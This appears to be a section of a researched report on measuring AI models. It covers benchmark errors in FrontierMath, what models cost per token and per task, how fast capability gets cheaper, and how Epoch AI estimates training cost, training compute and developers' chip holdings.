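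Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups:

| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Tuning would raise scores in the first column, but on Tier 4 the model did much better on the problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 20 withheld problems in Tier 4 and 53 in the lower tiers, the check could detect heavy tuning but would probably miss mild tuning.

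A more basic problem with FrontierMath was that some of its questions contained errors. Mathematicians had reviewed every question, but after second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later used 10% as a cautious figure. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

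The final count was higher still, at 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Mantell and Stewart describe the errors as "small but critical" and report that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar.

The faulty problems therefore did more to hide how close models were to solving FrontierMath than which model was ahead. If all 147 had caused the benchmark to reject correct answers, a perfect model would have scored only 58%. The ECI formula assumes that a capable enough model will approach 100%, so it would have treated a score near 58% as a middling result on a very hard benchmark. Errors like these can make the strongest models look weaker than they are, even when the models are ranked correctly.

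### From scores to work

Most of the studies so far use benchmarks to predict other benchmarks. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that systems that do well on standard tests often fail to be reliably useful in areas such as education, healthcare and software engineering. It warns against treating a convenient measure, such as the share of programs that pass their tests, as a measure of something broader, such as code quality. It also warns against taking what people achieve with an AI's help as a sign of lasting ability. The paper relies on existing findings and does not test an index against workplace results.

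*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a narrow test of whether scores on commonsense benchmarks predict how well models handle tasks that depend on what a speaker means in context. To separate common sense from general ability, the researchers controlled for model size and for scores on other tests, including GPQA Diamond. They then predicted results for model families they had left out of the fit. They call commonsense scores "an uneven predictor". A benchmark named after a skill may therefore add little to a general score as a predictor of performance on tasks that need that skill.

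Conversely, a general score can miss a specialised model's skill. Gringras and Salahshoor expect models adapted for medicine, law or teaching to get low ECI scores, since the index doesn't directly test those fields. Epoch AI agrees that specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A hospital that chose a model by its ECI score could overlook one better suited to its needs.

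Gringras and Salahshoor still used the ECI as their main scale and called it the least bad option. The obvious alternative, release date, can't separate Claude 3 Opus from the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet, which came out on the same day. But they warn against using the ECI to predict how a model will do on a specific task.

Epoch AI has also tried to measure work directly. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and had AI judges estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Mantell and Stewart report that on 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, the changes would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% earlier. This suggests that better models have increased output in at least one real job, although the estimates depend on AI judges and cover people who are unusually good at using these tools.

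The Codex figures don't show how much extra output a given rise in the ECI brings. Naam found that time horizons converted from the ECI differed greatly from OpenAI's internal figures, which is a reason not to read the converted hours as a forecast for everyday work.

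## What models cost to use and to train

People use the word "cost" for four different figures, which can move in opposite directions:

| Figure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List price | What a provider charges per million tokens | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 for input, $40 for output |
| Cost per task | The average bill for one benchmark task, counting all the tokens the model uses | Claude Fable 5.2: $26.54 on the Intelligence Index |
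| Price at fixed capability | The price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score | GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond: $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, $0.12 in December 2024 |
| Training cost | What the developer spent to make the model | Usually undisclosed |

### List prices

Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their leading models. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its price from $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens to $8 and $40. Artificial Analysis lists the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. One model can also have several prices. For instance, Anthropic's Fast mode doubles the token price for up to 2.5 times the speed.

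The price of cached input also matters for agents, because the harness resends the whole history so far to the model at each step of a job. Providers keep the processed text in a cache and charge less for reusing it. Cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra costs $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price.

Some providers also charge extra for storing the text. For Claude Opus 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) lists $5 per million tokens for ordinary input, $6.25 for writing to the cache and $0.50 for reading from it. Sending the same million tokens 20 times would cost $100 without the cache and $15.75 with it. The stored text expires after five minutes, so the saving disappears if the user waits longer than that between steps.

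### From tokens to cost per task

Artificial Analysis introduced cost per task in June 2026. At first it divided the total cost of running the Intelligence Index by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis now works out an average cost for each benchmark and weights it as the index does:

cost per task = sum over benchmarks of (weight × cost of the benchmark ÷ number of tasks)

The weighting makes a large difference. The current index has about 5,200 tasks, and 4,000 of them are single questions from AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. Those two benchmarks have 25% of the weight, but in an unweighted average they would count for 78%. The long office projects in AA-Briefcase would count for less than 2% instead of 15%.

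Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens of each type (ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and final answers) by that type's price. It takes the token counts from the provider where it can. For caching, it uses live measurements of how often the model's input typically comes from the cache, because the rate during one test run might be unusual.

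Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra show why the token counts matter. Both are at max effort here:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $8 | $10 |
| Output price per million tokens | $40 | $50 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 275 million | 54.3 million |
| Cost of those output tokens | $11,000 | $2,715 |
| Cost per task | $26.54 | $6.24 |
| Intelligence Index | 65 | 57 |

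Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper per token but writes five times as many tokens, so its output and the average task both cost about four times as much. It also scores 8 points higher.

The cost of input is harder to estimate because it depends on how much of the input comes from the cache. Artificial Analysis counted 28.3 billion input tokens for Fable 5.2, more than 100 for every output token. They would cost about $226,000 at full price, or around $5,000 if all of them came from the cache at a discount of about 98%. Each percentage point of input that misses the cache adds roughly $2,200, so five points cost as much as all the output. A customer whose work makes poor use of the cache could pay far more than $26.54 for a similar task.

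Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-priced line, would cost more per task than Anthropic's larger Opus 4.8 once Sonnet 5's promotional price ended. Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than the previous Sonnet model.

A model with higher token prices can also cost no more to use if it needs fewer tokens. When GPT-6 Astra came out, its token prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol, so the two cost about the same. On the company's Intelligence Index, Astra saved fewer tokens, so it cost more than Sol.

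Cost per task also depends on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives a cost of $1.67 per task under version 4.1.1 of the index. By the end of September the figure was $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and under version 5 it was $6.24. The list price stayed at $10 and $50. Neither costs nor scores are comparable across versions of the index.

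### What a chart of capability against cost adds

Artificial Analysis plots each model's index score against its cost per task. A model is on the Pareto frontier of this chart if no other model scores at least as high for less money. Artificial Analysis published these figures in October:

| Model and effort setting | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
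| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

In the chart, the third-ranked model, GPT-6.1 Sol, costs about an eighth as much per task as the first. GPT-6 Astra, in second place, scores 2 points higher than Sol and costs about $5 more per task. The top model scores one point higher than Astra and costs another $3.80 per task.

Some models cost more than others and score lower. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task, more than Opus 5.5, and scored lower. Running an expensive model at lower effort isn't necessarily a good way to save money. GPT-6.1 Terra at max effort cost $0.96 per task, slightly less than Opus 5.5 at low effort, and was among the ten highest-scoring models.

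Models don't stay on the frontier for long. In July, Artificial Analysis described how eight days of releases had changed it. Kimi K3 came within 3 points of Claude Fable 5 at $0.94 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1 point at $1.04, while Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 for roughly $0.94, about 15% of Astra's cost. Most of the models now on the frontier are OpenAI's, and the rest are Anthropic's and Meta's.

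The chart leaves out the cost of failure. A model uses tokens whether or not it succeeds, and someone may have to check the result. If each attempt costs $1 and half fail, each success costs at least $2, plus the checking. Paying $5 more for a slightly more reliable model could easily be worthwhile for a job that would otherwise take an expert an hour, but probably not for each of a million routine requests.

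### The price of reaching a fixed level

To measure how fast a given level of capability gets cheaper, Epoch AI picks a benchmark score that was once the best available. It goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any before it. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of those prices, and the slope gives the rate of decline. Each price is an average of the model's input and output prices, with input weighted three times as heavily as output.

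GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. These were the cheapest models at or above that score:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI's fitted line falls by a factor of 40 per year. Using only the first and last prices gives a factor of about 27. Most of the drop happened in the six months between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so neither figure describes a steady decline.

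Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50. Much of that range comes from converting drops over short periods into annual rates. The price of the cheapest model at GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on MMLU fell from $2.00 to $0.07 in 19 months, a 29-fold drop, or about 9-fold per year. At GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, a 62-fold drop, or about 900-fold per year on the fitted line. The annual rates therefore differ by a factor of 100, although the total drops differ only by a factor of two.

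The 900-fold figure is also based on only four models, and the last of them, Microsoft's Phi 4, barely qualified. It scored 53%, the same as GPT-4o, on a test where Epoch AI puts the standard error at around 3 points. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the line would have run through DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead, and the same calculation would have given a factor of about 150.

Some of the variation is probably real. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold per year, and prices fell faster even at performance levels that models had reached earlier. Epoch AI cites smaller models and better hardware as known causes. Lower profit margins may have contributed, but Epoch AI found no clear evidence of that. It warns that the fastest declines are the most recent and may not last.

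Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* dates the study to between April 2023 and March 2025. The study left out reasoning models, because they use so many more tokens that price per token is misleading. Its rates are therefore a poor guide to the cost of today's leading models, nearly all of which reason before they answer.

### Estimates that count tokens

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included reasoning models by pricing whole benchmark runs. They took the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests and multiplied it by prices from old copies of Artificial Analysis' website. They then fitted this equation, separately for each benchmark:

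log(cost of the run) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b<sub>2</sub> × time

Here p is the model's score as a fraction, and b<sub>2</sub> is how fast the cost changes at a given score. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year on GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME. The average fall on SWE-bench Verified was similar, but with only 21 data points the researchers could not rule out no fall at all.

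They offer three reasons why their rates of price decline are mostly lower than Epoch AI's: they count tokens, their price data starts in April 2024 and so misses the earliest declines, and they have far more models per benchmark. The start date is the least convincing reason, since Epoch AI's rates went up when it dropped the early data. Including reasoning models probably matters more.

Costs also fall at widely different rates within each benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the cost fell 31-fold per year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Like Epoch AI, they found that high levels of performance get cheaper much faster than low ones.

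Gundlach and colleagues also estimated roughly how much of the price decline is technical. They looked only at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell access to, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they found a remaining decline of about a factor of 3 per year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

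Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, groups models by market tier and finds much slower price declines. Prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models (a 47% annual fall) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (36%). These declines are probably slower because models within each tier keep improving. Economy customers pay less each year for a much better model, but the tier's price doesn't account for the improvement in quality.

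At the other extreme, Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarises a talk by Artificial Analysis, puts the fall in cost at 10 to 100 times within six to 18 months. In autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at 15% of the cost after 75 days. That sevenfold saving is real, but extrapolating it to a 10,000-fold fall over a year is meaningless.

### Have the best models become cheaper?

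The best models cost less per token than they did in 2023. By Epoch AI's average, which weights input and output token prices 3:1, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out and Claude 3 Opus cost $30 a year later. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $16.

The cost per task, however, has recently risen. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as finding that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut the price of cache reads by 75%. The cost per task then doubled, from $13.04 for Fable 5.1 to $26.54 for Fable 5.2, even though the list price fell by a fifth. The index had only a minor revision between the two measurements, so harder tests are unlikely to explain the increase. Both figures are for max effort, and customers can choose a lower setting.

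Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern over a longer period. When they did not adjust for scores, the average cost of running a model rose on GPQA Diamond and stayed roughly flat on SWE-bench Verified, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test. They attribute this to larger models and longer reasoning. According to the talk summarised by Conffab, agents may take 20 to 100 turns on a single task.

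Users who need only last year's level of capability can therefore expect to pay much less this year, though those who always use the best model at its highest setting may well pay more.

### The dollar cost of training

Training costs are harder to establish than prices, because the developer doesn't send anyone else the bill. Epoch AI records training costs in its model database alongside training compute. An estimate normally starts from the number of hours that chips spent on the run:

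chip-hours = training compute ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × 3,600)

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. On H100 chips that each did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, well below their theoretical maximum, a run of that size would need about 347 million chip-hours.

The price of a chip-hour depends on whether the developer rents or owns the chips. A developer that rents pays the market rate, assumed here to be a round $2. Epoch AI's figures for the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle give a rough guide to the cost of owning. The site cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of around 700,000 H100s, which comes to $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or $1.43 per hour over an assumed working life of four years. The site's 1.1 gigawatts of power is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour,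 electricity for the run would cost just under $40 million.

These assumptions give three very different answers for the same run:

| Way of counting | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Renting | 347 million hours at $2 | about $690 million |
| Owning, counting only the hours used | 347 million hours at $1.43, plus electricity | about $530 million |
| Buying enough chips to finish in 100 days | 145,000 chips at $50,000 | about $7.2 billion |

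These figures are illustrations, not xAI's actual costs. The rental price is higher than the cost of owning because it has to cover the owner's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chips. A developer's own chips have idle hours too. If they were idle half the time, each useful hour would cost $2.85, and renting would be cheaper. The developer would need the $7.2 billion before it could start, but that isn't really the cost of one model, because the chips can later train other models or serve customers.

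Small changes in the assumptions add up to a large change in the rental estimate. If each chip did between 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second and rented for between $1.50 and $3 an hour, the estimate would range from about $420 million to $1.4 billion. An error in the training compute would widen the range further, because doubling the compute doubles the cost. Electricity matters much less, since doubling its price would raise the cost of owning by about 7%.

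Staff can cost more than electricity. If 300 people worked on the model for a year at $1 million each, including shares, they would add $300 million, more than half the cost of owning the chips for the run. Estimators have to decide how to count people who worked on several models at once, whether to value shares at their price when granted or at today's price, and whether to include the experiments and failed runs that came before the final one. Two estimates of a model's training cost can therefore differ by hundreds of millions of dollars even if they use the same figure for the final run's computing power.

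## How computing power is estimated when developers do not report it

The cost calculations for Grok 4 started from an estimate of its training compute, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Some developers publish a figure, as Inflection AI did when it announced that it had used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train Inflection-2. When a developer publishes no figure, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, staff count the arithmetic operations that training required, calculate the compute from the hardware used, or infer it from benchmark scores.

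The total includes the computing used to train any earlier model that the developer built on, but the database records later fine-tuning separately. Operations on low-precision and high-precision numbers count equally, although chips can do low-precision operations faster.

### Counting the operations

For each token that a typical language model processes, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In training, the software then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

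training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the same data several times, each pass counts.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by 6 gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Many models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only these active parameters count toward the estimate. If a model had the same total size and training data as Llama 3.1 405B but used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An outsider who knew the total size but not the active share could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

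The formula is a shortcut for a longer calculation, which Epoch AI also shows, layer by layer, for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. Processing a token took 3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP, and training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens. Multiplying these together, and then by three to include the backward pass, gives 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. With the paper's 213 million parameters, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which is 38% too high. The main reason is that about 62 million of the parameters are in tables that turn words into numbers, and looking up a word takes almost no arithmetic. These tables make up a much smaller share of a very large model, so the shortcut works better there.

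### Working from the hardware

A developer may describe its chips without giving the model's size. The calculation is then:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that training achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

OpenAI stated that the large version of ImageGPT, its image generator from 2020, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. That could mean 250 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for ten days. A V100 can do up to 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation:

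2,500 × 125 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

Epoch AI had to assume both the utilisation and the 16-bit format. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The number format can matter more. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on one V100 but not the format, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information for either method.

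For the largest models, even the number of chips may be uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, based on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and the length of the training run.

Sometimes the only evidence of a model's computing power is what it cost to train. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's prices to calculate the amount of chip time. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Converting that range back into dollars would not provide independent evidence of what the model cost.

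### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

If a developer discloses neither the size of a model nor the hardware, researchers may still be able to estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI collected scores for models whose training compute it knew and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a model with unknown compute, it used each curve to find the compute that corresponded to the model's score, then took the median of these estimates across benchmarks.

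Suppose that on some benchmark, models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP typically score 50% and those trained with 10<sup>25</sup> score 70%. On an S-curve through those points, a score of 75% corresponds to 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 80% to 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A difference of five percentage points, which could come from a different prompt or harness, more than doubles the estimate. Taking the median of estimates from many benchmarks reduces this problem.

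This method produced the estimates of 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4o. Epoch AI tested it by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest:

| Left out of the fit | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 times too high |
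| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.5 times too low |
| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest model | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.1 times too low |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle model | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.2 times too high |
| Whole Llama 3 family: largest model | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 times too high |

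Across all the models tested, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a very large training run from a small one, but they can't reliably show whether a model is above or below a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model were both trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the estimates for both were above that figure.

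Cleaner data, better algorithms or training specifically for the tests will raise a model's score, and therefore its compute estimate, even if the developer used no more compute. This may have happened with DeepSeek-V2. To limit the problem, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But training methods keep improving, so the reference models go out of date. Epoch AI gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than the others it had estimated this way, and the estimate would probably have been too high.

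The method fails for reasoning models because part of their score comes from extra computation when they answer, and using the curves would wrongly credit that part to training. Epoch AI therefore does not apply the curves to models such as OpenAI's o1. This rules the method out for nearly all of today's leading models, which are also the models outsiders know least about.

Researchers also can't use compute estimates based on benchmark scores to study how capability depends on compute. If they plotted GPT-4o's scores against a compute figure derived from those same scores, the model would fall close to the expected curve however much compute OpenAI had really used. The figure couldn't show that a developer trains unusually efficiently either, because the method assumes normal efficiency. Epoch AI records how it obtained each estimate so that researchers can filter out those based on benchmark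 scores.

Estimates based on benchmark scores are more useful for other questions. In an analysis using data from January 2025, Epoch AI compared how fast training compute was growing in China and elsewhere. Its main dataset had no figures for 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it added estimates from their benchmark scores. Since late 2021, the training compute of leading language models had grown 2.9-fold per year in China and 4.8-fold per year elsewhere. Adding the 11 estimates made no noticeable difference to the conclusion.

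### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI gives each record one of three labels, which correspond to 90% intervals:

| Label | True value should be within | Range for an estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

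An estimate is "confident" if the developer reported the number or everything needed to calculate it. It can also be "confident" if only the utilisation is missing, since utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. If the number format is missing, as it is for MedBERT, the estimate could be "likely" instead. If the number of chips and the training time are informed guesses, the estimate is usually "speculative".

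The label covers a model's parameter count, training data size and compute, and it reflects whichever of the three is least certain. A compute figure can therefore be more certain than its label suggests.

The labels are broad categories, not ranges calculated for each model. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, the label would mean that GPT-4 used between 6.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The top of that range is higher than the estimate for Grok 4, which came out more than two years later.

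Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4-fold per year since 2010. At that rate, an error by a factor of 3 equals about nine months of growth, and an error by a factor of 31 equals more than two years. Errors of this size often make comparisons between two models from the same year unreliable, but a long-term trend can still be accurate if the estimates are as often too high as too low.

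### Which models used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Epoch AI has used all these methods to list the models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a level that matters in European law. It identified 33 and could not rule out another 22 that it believed were below that level.

The search began with new releases from leading developers, models with high scores, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models. Staff reviewed all recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for such a run: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They checked other developers more briefly.

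To find large models from less well-known companies, staff looked for models that scored at least as high as the lowest score among GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all of which they believed to be above the compute threshold. On Chinese leaderboards, they looked at every model that scored higher than models known to be just below the threshold. This method could miss a model that used a lot of compute but scored badly, and it covers only models that developers have made public.

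Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute was slightly under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI added OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 to its list of models estimated to exceed that threshold because their videos were better and their developers had more hardware. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models above the threshold.

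The evidence varies greatly from one entry to another:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | The developer's announcement |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Training cost and cloud prices |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Hardware and training time |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Parameters and training data |
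| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Comparison with Anthropic's other models |
| o3 | None | Probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o |

Only nine of the 33 estimates have the list's "high-precision" label, and eight models have no estimate. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a small error could move them off the list. One of these is Inflection-2.5. Its developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10<sup>25</sup> because it assumed the model needed at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2.

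The count of 33 is therefore not a firm minimum, and adding the 22 uncertain models would not give a firm maximum. The newest models on the list are Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Veo 3, so the count only covers models released by about June 2025, before Grok 4 and GPT-5.

There must be many more such models now, since Epoch AI counted roughly two new ones a month during 2024. By its estimates, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated the trend and projected that about 30 models would be above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027.

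### Estimating computing power from chips, power and buildings

Developers can hide the details of a training run more easily than the chips and buildings it requires. Chip companies report their revenue, data centres need permits, and satellites can photograph cooling equipment. These sources show how much computing power a company has, but not how much it used for a particular model.

The usual unit for these estimates is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that this unit compares a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for differences in memory and networking, which also affect how much useful work a chip can do.

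Epoch AI uses Nvidia's quarterly revenue to estimate how many chips the company has sold. It splits the revenue among types of chip using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each share by an estimated price per chip. For Google's TPUs, it estimates what Google paid Broadcom, which supplies them, and what each chip cost. Its figures for Huawei come from outside analysts.

Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's chip sales can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low. The Hopper estimate is closer, but it is a weaker test of the model because Epoch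 AI had taken Huang's statement into account when it set its price range.

Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. The cloud company CoreWeave once said it took about three months to put delivered chips into use, and later cut that to weeks. When sales are growing fast, even a short delay means a large share of the chips a company owns are still in boxes or half-installed.

Epoch AI often begins its estimate for an individual data centre with a satellite image. Staff identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans. They then estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and so how much power the computers can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit document.

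The next step is to convert power into a number of chips. Based on power figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 100 megawatts could run about 69,000 H100s or about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which together have the computing power of 121,000 H100s. A building's computing power therefore depends heavily on which chips it holds. If nothing is known about the chips, Epoch AI infers their type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

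Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's results were 77% to 118% of that figure. But staff had adjusted the model using those same cases, so errors at new sites could be larger. They estimate that a power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. When staff mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size.

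Combining several sources works better than relying on one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, including direct reports of power capacity and its own models of the cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and staff settled on 147.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

Knowing who owns the chips doesn't settle who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but use many of them for advertising and other services, and Google also rents some out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, estimates what five developers had available for research, training and serving users in December 2025:

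| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A power figure from OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
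| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and satellite images |

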